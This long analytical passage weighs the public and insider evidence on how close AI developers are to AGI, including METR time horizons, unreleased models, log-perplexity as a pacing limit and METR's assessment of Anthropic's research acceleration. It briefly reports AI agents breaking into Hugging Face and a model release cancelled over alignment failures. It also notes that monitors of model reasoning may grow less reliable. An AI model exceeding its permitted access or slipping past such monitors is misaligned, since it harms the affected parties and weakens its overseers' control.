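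METR's estimates for the best models are very uncertain. It put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take a person. The top of the interval is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, which is over a year of progress at the pace METR had found, one doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 appeared to have twice the horizon of the previous leader, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but the estimates were too uncertain to establish that Anthropic was ahead. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein insists that METR means it when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy".

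For anyone judging how close a rival is to AGI, METR's limited coverage is a bigger problem than its modelling choices. Capping task lengths at eight hours, for example, would lower the 50% horizons by only 10 to 15%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* covers only public models, and METR warns there that it may be late with some releases and skip others.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's evidence with a new suite of much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's summary that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, it would grow about a hundredfold in two years, to roughly two working years. A judge who took this projection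 literally might decide that the trigger was close.

The same update also gives the best public reason not to take it literally. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations and that its researchers scored them and found none useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers have improved their models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success and works best where a computer can check the answer. A computer can't check in the same way whether a research direction is well chosen or a client's plan is wise.

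Witkin's *Against the METR graph* makes a harsher version of this objection, relying mostly on METR's own admissions about its original task suite. A computer scored every task automatically, no task involved working with anyone else, and few required the model to use resources sparingly or punished mistakes. Witkin concludes that the graph reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. That goes too far, because a model that fails these tasks would surely fail the harder ones in real jobs, and models used to fail nearly all of them. But a model that succeeds on these tasks could still fail the harder ones.

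Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares benchmark horizons with the lengths of real research tasks that staff at OpenAI and Google give their models. At an 80% success rate, the real tasks take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The horizons Naam extrapolates from ECI scores are 33 and 41 times longer. Part of the difference comes from how human time is counted, since METR's lengths are for a skilled programmer new to the problem, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. That would leave a factor of three or four, or only six to eight months of progress at the rate METR reports. Naam responds that the gap has been widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

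### Models the public cannot test

In April 2026, OpenAI's public models appeared to be about five months ahead of Anthropic's. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 on the ECI, while Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best generally available model, scored 155.9. But Anthropic was withholding another model, Mythos, from the public. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos at carrying out a cyberattack, or slightly worse. That comparison covers only hacking, but it makes a five-month lead hard to believe. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, and the gap in public scores disappeared too.

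Outsiders can't compare some of OpenAI's models. OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Cyber, which found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, to security customers it has approved. It cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures, the newsletter writer Zvi reported in *AI #188*, and offered a cheaper model instead. Axios reported that within a week of Astra's launch, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had produced a proof for one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, so OpenAI already had a better model than the one it was selling as its best. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon before outsiders could try it, so for a while Google's own benchmark results were the only ones available.

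Anthropic is in the same position. When METR examined the company in the autumn of 2026, it had three internal models better than any the public had seen, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that including unreleased models raised an estimate of Anthropic's research acceleration from 1.7 to 1.9 times. Models on sale also do more inside a company than outside it. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, guesses that developers run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary users do.

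Public releases therefore show only the minimum a rival can do. If a company keeps a model in-house for six months while the frontier moves at its usual pace, the public figures understate its position by about seven points, which is most of the gap between Anthropic and Google in the August table. The bias is worse when OpenAI is the judge, because its staff know OpenAI's internal models but only the rival's released ones. Unless they deliberately leave out what they know about their own company, they will tend to conclude that nobody is ahead of OpenAI.

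### What developers publish

Papers used to make up for some of this, because in 2018 a competitor could often read how another lab had built its best system. OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it expected to publish less in time but to share more safety, policy and standards research. Judging by what the leading developers released in 2026, that prediction was roughly right. They publish safety documents for new models and, increasingly, measurements of their own research, but not most of the details of how they build their models.

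The fullest example is OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which reports how often OpenAI's coding agents (models that carry out a task on their own, step by step) finish real research tasks. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a model, 35% at launching it, and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

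OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up to keep these agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. This resembles the AI Futures Project's test for an automated coder, in which a company would rather give up all its engineers than the AI. But OpenAI's researchers were answering for a limited period and about a different kind of staff, and people tend to overstate what they would give up in a hypothetical trade. Still, the survey provides a figure where most of the debate is qualitative, and 40% is well below the 100% in the AI Futures Project's test.

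Outsiders cannot correct these figures for changes in the tasks staff give the models. As models improve, staff may give them harder tasks, which lowers the success rate, or learn which tasks not to give them, which raises it. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, mentions OpenAI's warning that the mix of tasks may have changed.

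The larger difficulty is that rivals don't publish the same things. Google released one chart like OpenAI's, for a single period, when it announced Gemini 4 Argon. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed, and calls this irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. Anthropic did give METR access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That motive is partly about safety and partly about competition, and both give a company more to hide as its research improves. OpenAI has asked for mandatory reporting of such measures. It also published figures on how well its base models predict text, and called on others to do the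 same.

A computer-checked proof is hard to fake or redact. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that in November Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so nobody has to trust the company. Such a proof also lets a judge learn something about a developer's best models before they go on sale. But mathematics is the clearest case of work that can be checked automatically, and a model that excels at it may still be poor at jobs that can't be. The proof is therefore strong evidence about mathematics and weaker evidence about most paid work.

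### What leaders say, and how their claims have turned out

A chief executive knows what the company's internal models can do, so their statements might reveal what releases and papers don't. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI, was starting to happen across the industry. In *AI #197*, Zvi reports a sequel on what legislation should require. Also in September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

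None of this is a forecast of AGI in the Charter's sense. Amodei and Pachocki were arguing for caution and gave no odds. OpenAI's target falls within the two-year window, but it is only a goal, and it concerns AI research rather than most paid work. Taken at face value, it would also make the trigger harder to meet, because it implies that OpenAI itself is moving fast.

Altman has come closer to the wording of the clause. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes him as saying in January 2025 that "AGI will probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. If "probably" means a chance above 50%, and he still believed this in January 2027, his view would amount to better-than-even odds of AGI within two years. He could reasonably have lowered the odds by then, because two of the four years would have passed without AGI (unless Astra counts). He also didn't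 say who would develop it.

It is too early to judge that prediction, but others can now be checked. OpenAI aimed to build an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and it announced that month that it had succeeded. A month later, it reported that its agents finished about a third of half-day research tasks unaided. Whether that amounts to an intern is a matter of judgment. Because OpenAI chose the goal, defined it and measured the result itself, the claim shows little more than that OpenAI is moving at roughly the speed it planned.

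DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said in April 2026 that its V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models. The gap appears longer on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 149.2, a level that OpenAI had passed with GPT-5 more than eight months earlier. The company's claim is possible only if the model's true score is near the top of its 90% interval. In that case, the first better model would be one that Google released five months before DeepSeek's.

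Anthropic seems to have erred in the other direction, by underestimating its own progress. It has said it would take extra precautions once AI lets it make two years of progress in one, and in August 2026 it reported that it didn't believe its models had reached that point. METR's best estimate for October was that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. This hardly refutes Anthropic's statement, because METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times, and the rate may have risen after August. But by November, the August statement alone would have been a poor basis for judging how close Anthropic was to the threshold.

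Outside forecasters, who have less to gain, have also guessed both too low and too high. In January 2026 Cotra's median guess was that the best 50% time horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours. Within seven weeks she called her software forecasts much too conservative. By November the best horizon was about a working week, near the top of her range, although it was measured on a different suite of tasks. According to Naam, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027* overstated the length of real research tasks AI can now do by more than a hundred times. Zvi calculates that research acceleration is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both may be right, since Naam is measuring tasks and Zvi the speed of a whole company.

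Leaders benefit from seeming close to AGI when they are raising money or recruiting, but from seeming far from it when being close could bring regulation or trigger a commitment they have made.

Statements deserve more weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, left the company in September and accused both it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, though he gave no date. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported him and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Such warnings can be sincere even if AGI is still eight or nine years away.

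### Computing power, spending and hiring

Computing power is the hardest of these signs for a company to disguise, because data centres are large and their suppliers report sales. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* says the US has about ten times China's computing power, and that this gives American models a lead of about seven months. If leads grow with the logarithm of computing power, having twice as much gives a lead of only about two months. The differences between the leading American companies are probably closer to twofold than tenfold, so counting chips won't show which of them is six months ahead. It could still rule out a small developer.

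Tracking a rival's chips could also miss an important change. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so someone who followed only Anthropic's chips would have expected no acceleration.

Researchers' use of AI agents would be a better indicator if rivals published it. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October at list prices, up from about $1,500 in September, and the top tenth used $23,000 or more. OpenAI also counts the agents' running time in eight-hour working days. By that count, agents ran for 5.7 working days per researcher each day, up from 0.5. The growth shows that researchers find agents worth using, but it doesn't measure output, because an agent can run all night on something useless.

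Hiring is ambiguous evidence of how close a company is to AGI. The effort that OpenAI's researchers record on safety and alignment grew by 77% from January to September, partly through new staff. OpenAI may have expected AGI soon, or it may have been responding to its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, an AI firm that hosts models and data. OpenAI writes that the growth picked up after that incident.

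A few signs would be much stronger, but nobody has reported them so far. One is a developer that stops hiring engineers and researchers, or lets many go, while its models improve as fast as before. Another is a developer that takes computing power away from paying customers to run its own agents, since it gives up revenue every day it does so. Anthropic has also just sold shares to the public, so it now faces legal penalties if it misleads investors about its prospects. A filing that warned shareholders it might stop selling its best models would therefore be stronger evidence than any essay or interview. Widespread replacement of people in ordinary jobs would settle the question, but by then it would be too late for OpenAI's help to matter.

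### Whether public evidence could be enough

The argument for relying on public evidence is that the judge needs to know little, because better-than-even odds are a low standard of proof. A judge can estimate the most progress a rival could have made from what it has released and the longest it could plausibly have withheld something better. Competition keeps that time short. While Anthropic was withholding Mythos, OpenAI sold a model nearly as good at hacking, and two months later Anthropic was selling a stronger one. Companies also like to boast about unreleased models, as OpenAI did with its proof.

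Public measurements have also detected changes in pace before. Epoch AI found from benchmark scores alone that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024, and METR's time horizons show a similar change later that year. Where a company has published its own version of the index, it roughly agrees with the public one. OpenAI reports that its frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, and Epoch AI's public figure since late 2024 is 14 points a year. Public evidence may well be enough for a judge who had to answer in December 2026. Models still fail at work that needs judgment, and OpenAI's agents complete about a third of half-day tasks. Even if every rival had made an extra six months of progress in secret, none would have a system that does most paid work.

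However, the gap between a developer's public releases and its best internal models can change, and it widens most for the careful kind of rival the clause is about. Such a developer is the most likely to withhold a dangerous model, as Anthropic did with Mythos, or to cancel a release because of alignment problems. So the rival that most deserves help may look further behind in public than a reckless one with the same technology. Commercial motives could later widen the gap too, because once a model greatly speeds up a developer's own research, keeping it becomes more attractive than selling it to competitors.

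If research also accelerates, the same delay hides a larger gap in capability. A developer that kept its best models to itself for a year and improved them at twice the usual pace would be about 28 ECI points ahead of its own products. That is more than the gap between OpenAI's first reasoning models, from September 2024, and Claude Fable 5. Nobody has shown that any developer is in that position, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is the only outside evidence on the pace. But a judge relying only on releases, papers and interviews could not rule it out.

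## What published training measurements add

A judge who has only a rival's releases, papers and interviews has to guess how good its unreleased models are. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gave the log-perplexity of the company's models since GPT-3.5, including one it had not released. He argued that developers should use the measure to compare their models. If they all published it, a judge could follow a rival's training before any product appeared.

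### How log-perplexity works

A language model reads text as tokens, which are short strings such as a word, part of a word or a bracket. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each next token in a huge body of text. At every position it gives a probability to each token that could follow. Log-perplexity depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ log *p*ᵢ

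*N* is the number of tokens in the test text, and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to token *i*, given the tokens before it. If the model gave four tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, the penalties, using natural logarithms, are 0.11, 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30, and their average is 0.83. More than two-thirds of the total comes from the token with probability 0.1. A perfect predictor would score 0. Researchers also call this average cross-entropy loss, or pretraining loss.

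Because a model might have memorised text it was trained on, developers keep some text out of training, called a held-out dataset, and test every model on it. The Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code. Private code works well for this because it isn't on the internet. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* says OpenAI turned away from public benchmarks because they are often online, so models see the same questions, or close variants, during training.

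A lower loss tends to come with new abilities because a model that has learned the easy tokens can improve mainly on the hard ones. Even a weak model can guess a closing bracket or a variable name that appeared two lines earlier, but guessing which value a half-written function should return requires some grasp of what the function is for. The hard tokens are a small share of the text, so improving on them changes the average only slightly. A model that doubled the probability it gave to the right token in the hardest tenth of a text would lower its average loss by only 0.07, which is nearly the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

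### OpenAI's series

The table lists the main values. The third column converts each into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the correct token. This conversion assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual in machine learning.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What Pachocki associates with this level |
|---|---|---|---|
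| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| GPT-6.2 | about 0.76 | 47% | New results on open problems in mathematics |
| Unreleased model | about 0.73 | 48% | Nothing specific |

He also associates values below 0.8 with a jump in hacking ability. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved mathematical problems for more than a year, and he writes that the results became groundbreaking once it switched to a model at about 0.76. He expects more such changes between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

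*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the series' log-perplexity values for OpenAI's released models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year from February, seven times as fast. At the newer rate, the gap between GPT-6.2 and the unreleased model equals a little over two months of progress, and a developer at 0.73 would reach Pachocki's next window in two to four months. These conversions are rough because the faster rate is based on less than a year of models.

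A footnote in the post, which Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises, attributes the change mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to AI automating its own development. But Pachocki expects automation to matter soon. He thinks AI could produce an avalanche of basic advances in pretraining as early as 2027, well within a two-year window starting now.

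Because of that worry, he proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He expects the monitors that read a model's written reasoning to become less reliable as models improve, and gives a successor to them as an example of a sufficient advance. He set no first limit and no date (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*).

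Pachocki admits that publishing the series "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". OpenAI published it anyway, hoping others would do the same. Anyone at OpenAI judging whether a rival is close to AGI would need to know where competitors stand, especially to decide whether one of them is likely to get there "before we do".

### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft replied first. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for MAI-2 Base, a model that had finished pretraining but not the later stages. This figure is directly comparable to OpenAI's because Microsoft had permission to test the model on OpenAI's own dataset, and the two companies use the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. In a passage that Zvi quotes, Suleyman places the model in the same ballpark as the one underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

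MAI-2 Base trails GPT-6.2 by about 0.06 in log-perplexity. At OpenAI's 2026 pace that is four and a half months of progress, but at its earlier pace it would be more than two and a half years. To convert the gap into a lead, a judge has to know how fast the developers are improving now, which a single published value can't show.

Few rivals could repeat Microsoft's test. According to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026), Microsoft is a shareholder in OpenAI and holds a licence to its models and other intellectual property until 2032. OpenAI is unlikely to share its private code with Google or Anthropic, and neither would likely use OpenAI's tokenizer.

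Comparing log-perplexities can be badly misleading when models use different tokenizers. Suppose two models predict the same text equally well, each with an average error of 0.2 per byte (roughly one character in English text or code). If the first model's tokens average 4 bytes, its log-perplexity is 4 × 0.2 = 0.80. If the second model's tokens average 3.2 bytes, its log-perplexity is 3.2 × 0.2 = 0.64. The second model looks better by 0.16, slightly more than the whole gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6.2, only because each of its predictions covers less text.

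Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte instead. This means dividing the total error by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how anyone cuts it up, and converting natural logarithms to base 2:

bits per byte = log-perplexity ÷ (average bytes per token × 0.693)

Both models in the example come out at 0.29 bits per byte. Better predictions allow text to be compressed further. A byte normally takes up 8 bits, so a program that used either model's predictions could shrink the text to about one twenty-eighth of its size.

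Bits per byte corrects for differences between tokenizers but not for the choice of text. A developer that trains heavily on code will look better on OpenAI's dataset than one whose training data contains more prose, but the order might reverse on a set of novels. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build one dataset for testing every frontier company. The dataset would have to stay secret so that developers couldn't train on it.

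Anthropic responded on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve. Like OpenAI's, it shows loss falling over time. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool, partly because it helps to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He is less enthusiastic about basing a limit on it, where he sees three drawbacks that a full system for slowing AI development would have to make up for. Zvi had expected the legal restrictions that follow Anthropic's share sale to keep the company quiet until 14 December.

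A judge can follow Anthropic's pace from its curve, because a sudden steepening is informative whichever tokenizer was used. To say which company is ahead, the judge would also need to know that both had used comparable text and units.

Google appears not to have published a figure. According to PYMNTS, researchers at Google DeepMind caution that a low score does not prove accuracy. The score is an average, and a long document contains so many easy tokens that a model can get the few crucial ones wrong and still get a low score.

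### What the number misses

Log-perplexity measures a model at the end of pretraining. Developers then train it further, mostly by reinforcement learning, and teach it to reason in writing before it answers. Pachocki concedes, in a list of weaknesses that Mint's *Explained* reproduces, that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity.

Zvi points out that the series barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In that period OpenAI built its reasoning models, and its models' scores on the AGI test by Hendrycks and colleagues more than doubled. A judge who had followed only pretraining would have concluded at the end of 2025 that OpenAI had made little progress.

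The omission could matter even more in future. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that further training alone could turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, a rival could approach AGI while its log-perplexity stayed flat. Pachocki answers that pretraining creates the abilities and later training draws them out, and that log-perplexity should be used alongside other measures anyway. This is reasonable for a shared limit, which can slow development even if it leaves some routes open. It is less helpful for judging a rival, which requires knowing how far the rival has come by any route.

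Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of measurement. Zvi doubts this, though he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. A small sample of one company's code is a narrow test, and if OpenAI's newer models trained on more code written in the same style, they would predict the sample better without being more capable in general.

The series may also not correct for OpenAI's switch to a new tokenizer with GPT-4o in 2024. The new tokenizer has about twice as many tokens, so its tokens are probably longer on average, and longer tokens raise the error per token. Without a correction, the switch would have hidden some progress around that time and made the early years look flatter than they were. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

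A developer could also manipulate the figure. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, although it could do almost everything an ordinary model can. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but subtler ones exist, and it isn't always clear what counts as cheating. For example, a company might have honest reasons for training a model to predict several tokens at a time. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little more to bring out hidden abilities.

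Nobody knows the floor, the lowest value the number can reach. Some of what programmers write is arbitrary, so no model can predict all of it, and Pachocki expects improvements to look smaller as models approach the floor. If the floor is 0.50, the step from GPT-6.2 to the unreleased model removed about 12% of the avoidable error. If it is 0.65, the same step removed 27%. A rival whose curve flattened could be running out of ideas or close to the floor, where Pachocki expects small gains to bring larger increases in ability.

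### Whether a rival's value could show that AGI is close

If Google announced a log-perplexity of 0.70 on OpenAI's dataset with OpenAI's tokenizer, a judge could reasonably conclude that Google's pretraining was about two months ahead of the best model in OpenAI's series. That would help the judge assess the clause's "before we do" condition, but it would give almost no indication of whether Google had a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years.

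There is no established rule for inferring a model's abilities from these values. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which value, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, says that nobody on Earth predicted it. The right-hand column of the table was written with hindsight and covers only one company's models. Zvi adds that the link between values and abilities may be weaker than it looks, because almost everything about AI models has improved over time, so any two improvements will appear related.

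The series gives a judge no basis for predicting the value at which breakthroughs in most paid work will come. Mathematical breakthroughs came at 0.76, but the series supports a guess of 0.65 for most paid work no better than it supports 0.55, or the possibility that no value is low enough without some further invention. Success in one field is also weak evidence of success in others. In the same autumn that OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics, its agents still failed at most half-day research tasks.

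Developers could write down in advance what they expect a model with a log-perplexity of 0.70 to be able to do, and then check. After two or three rounds, a judge would know whether log-perplexity predicts abilities or only correlates with them. For now, it is better evidence of the pace of progress than of what a model can do. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, so a judge could see the curve steepen months before the resulting model goes on sale. The judge would then need to revise any estimate that assumed the old pace, and by a large amount if the change was as big as OpenAI's.

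### OpenAI's statement of 30 November

Eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI made the measure part of its official position on superintelligence. In its 30 November statement, OpenAI proposed two principles for shared standards. The first is to limit how much smarter than people AI becomes, with limits that could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The second is to require developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before they pass each successive capability threshold.

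OpenAI calls perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and considers it, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for these thresholds. It wants the test for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can still monitor the model. But perplexity, like an IQ score, is of little use for judging whether its subject can do a particular job.

In the statement, OpenAI also complains that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards", and gives its own costly pause in September as an example. OpenAI has an interest in making this argument, because it would like its competitors to bear the same costs. But it probably doesn't know what standards they follow, since developers rarely let each other see how they test and contain their models.

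The Charter's clause applies only to a "safety-conscious" project, so OpenAI would have to know a rival's safety standards before deciding to stand down, and it has now said publicly that it doesn't. Perplexity figures from every developer would not provide that information, because they describe how capable a model is and not how carefully its developer handles it. The proposed thresholds might, if a developer had to show others its safeguards before crossing one. Anyone judging a rival would then have evidence of both how close it is to AGI and how careful it is.

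## What an outside assessor saw inside Anthropic

Besides publishing measurements, Anthropic let staff from METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, examine its internal records from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was speeding up its research. They saw scores for models that nobody outside the company had used, measurements from training, and forecasts for a future model. METR's question was narrower than whether Anthropic was close to AGI, but its assessment is the best test so far of how much access a judge would need and how much a rival would let anyone publish.

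### What Anthropic let METR see

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the METR team was equivalent to about two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen members of staff and studied a large amount of data. METR's list of this data, which Zvi quotes, includes the benchmark scores of internal models, the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, training compute in many areas, headcount, and which staff Anthropic credits with which advances. METR also saw how much Anthropic spent on running AI agents, how much code its teams produced, how much each team thought AI was helping, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

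The interviews covered a wide range of topics fixed in advance, but Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive ones and in a few cases withheld information it considered too sensitive. METR also relied on two Anthropic researchers, whom it believed to be the company's best-informed people on measuring acceleration, to collect data and comment on the analysis. An outside assessor probably can't avoid relying on insiders, because it can't tell from training results alone which runs were failed experiments. But a company that wanted to mislead its assessor would have had plenty of opportunity.

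Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models, so it worked from records and interviews. This does little harm to an estimate of a change in pace, because a test that overrates every model by the same amount doesn't affect the measured rate of improvement. But a judge deciding whether a model could do most paid work would have much weaker evidence without using it.

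Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached any conclusion on this. Of METR's planned checks, this was the most relevant to whether Anthropic is "safety-conscious", which OpenAI's clause also requires.

METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also said it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions. These conflicts are modest and METR disclosed them, but OpenAI would want to weigh them before giving up its business based on METR's assessment.

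### How METR estimated the speed-up

METR's main figure comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before.

METR gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 times, but the real uncertainty is wider. As Brinsa explains, the interval covers only the error in each model's score, and the result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. The index has no natural unit, so the analyst has to choose how far apart to space the tasks. Wider spacing between the hardest tasks gives more points to a model that solves a few more of them, which makes recent progress look faster. METR's alternative assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, Anthropic would have gained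 about five weeks in a year.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny summarises METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier figures may understate how well it was doing, in which case part of the apparent speed-up isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the other companies' scores are the misleading ones. The lower figure matters for applying the words "before we do", because if the whole field has sped up by 1.4 times, OpenAI shares much of Anthropic's gain, and Anthropic's lead grows more slowly than the 1.9 figure implies.

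METR based its overall judgment on the index and other evidence, some of which it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project, though not all, concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. It said the estimate could be too low because some growth rates had risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes understated how fast models' real-world effects were growing. The estimate could be too high because the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

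The result carries some extra weight because METR had expected otherwise. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power, so METR thought a marked speed-up would require a remarkable increase in something else. Zvi notes that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. People who knew the public evidence well changed their minds after getting inside access. Zvi was hardly surprised, and says that people inside the companies had been describing the situation this way all along.

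### Why unreleased models raised the estimate

Anthropic's own published estimates had been climbing for weeks. Zvi reports that the figure was at least 1.5 times in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's figure rose to 1.9 with the three unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

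An invented example shows how a few extra models can matter so much. Suppose a company's best model gained one point a month until October 2025. By the following June, its best released model has gained 14 points instead of the 8 expected at the old pace, so the company seems to be moving 1.75 times as fast. The pace may have risen for good, or the company may have made a single leap of 6 points in the spring and then gone back to one point a month. By October 2026, the total gain would be 21 points in the first case and 18 in the second. If an internal model finished that month has gained 23, the single leap becomes hard to believe and the estimate rises to 1.9.

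Something similar happened with Anthropic's real models. Zvi writes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Brinsa more cautiously writes that the newer models made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump. Brinsa's version seems right, because three models finished within about four months are a short record and may share an advance that Anthropic won't repeat.

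METR placed an unreleased model on the same timeline as the released ones by using the day it became available to most Anthropic employees. A judge could ask every rival for that date and an index score. A competitor couldn't learn from either how the company built the model, and Anthropic let METR publish the trend with its internal models included. This is probably the easiest evidence to get from inside a company.

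### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

Anyone judging whether Anthropic is close to AGI needs to know why it sped up, as well as by how much. If it sped up because it hired many good researchers, the effect might fade once hiring slowed, but if AI was the cause, better models could bring a larger speed-up.

With training compute ruled out, METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thought that other factors had played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the current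 pace to AI, so outsiders cannot check the 80% estimate.

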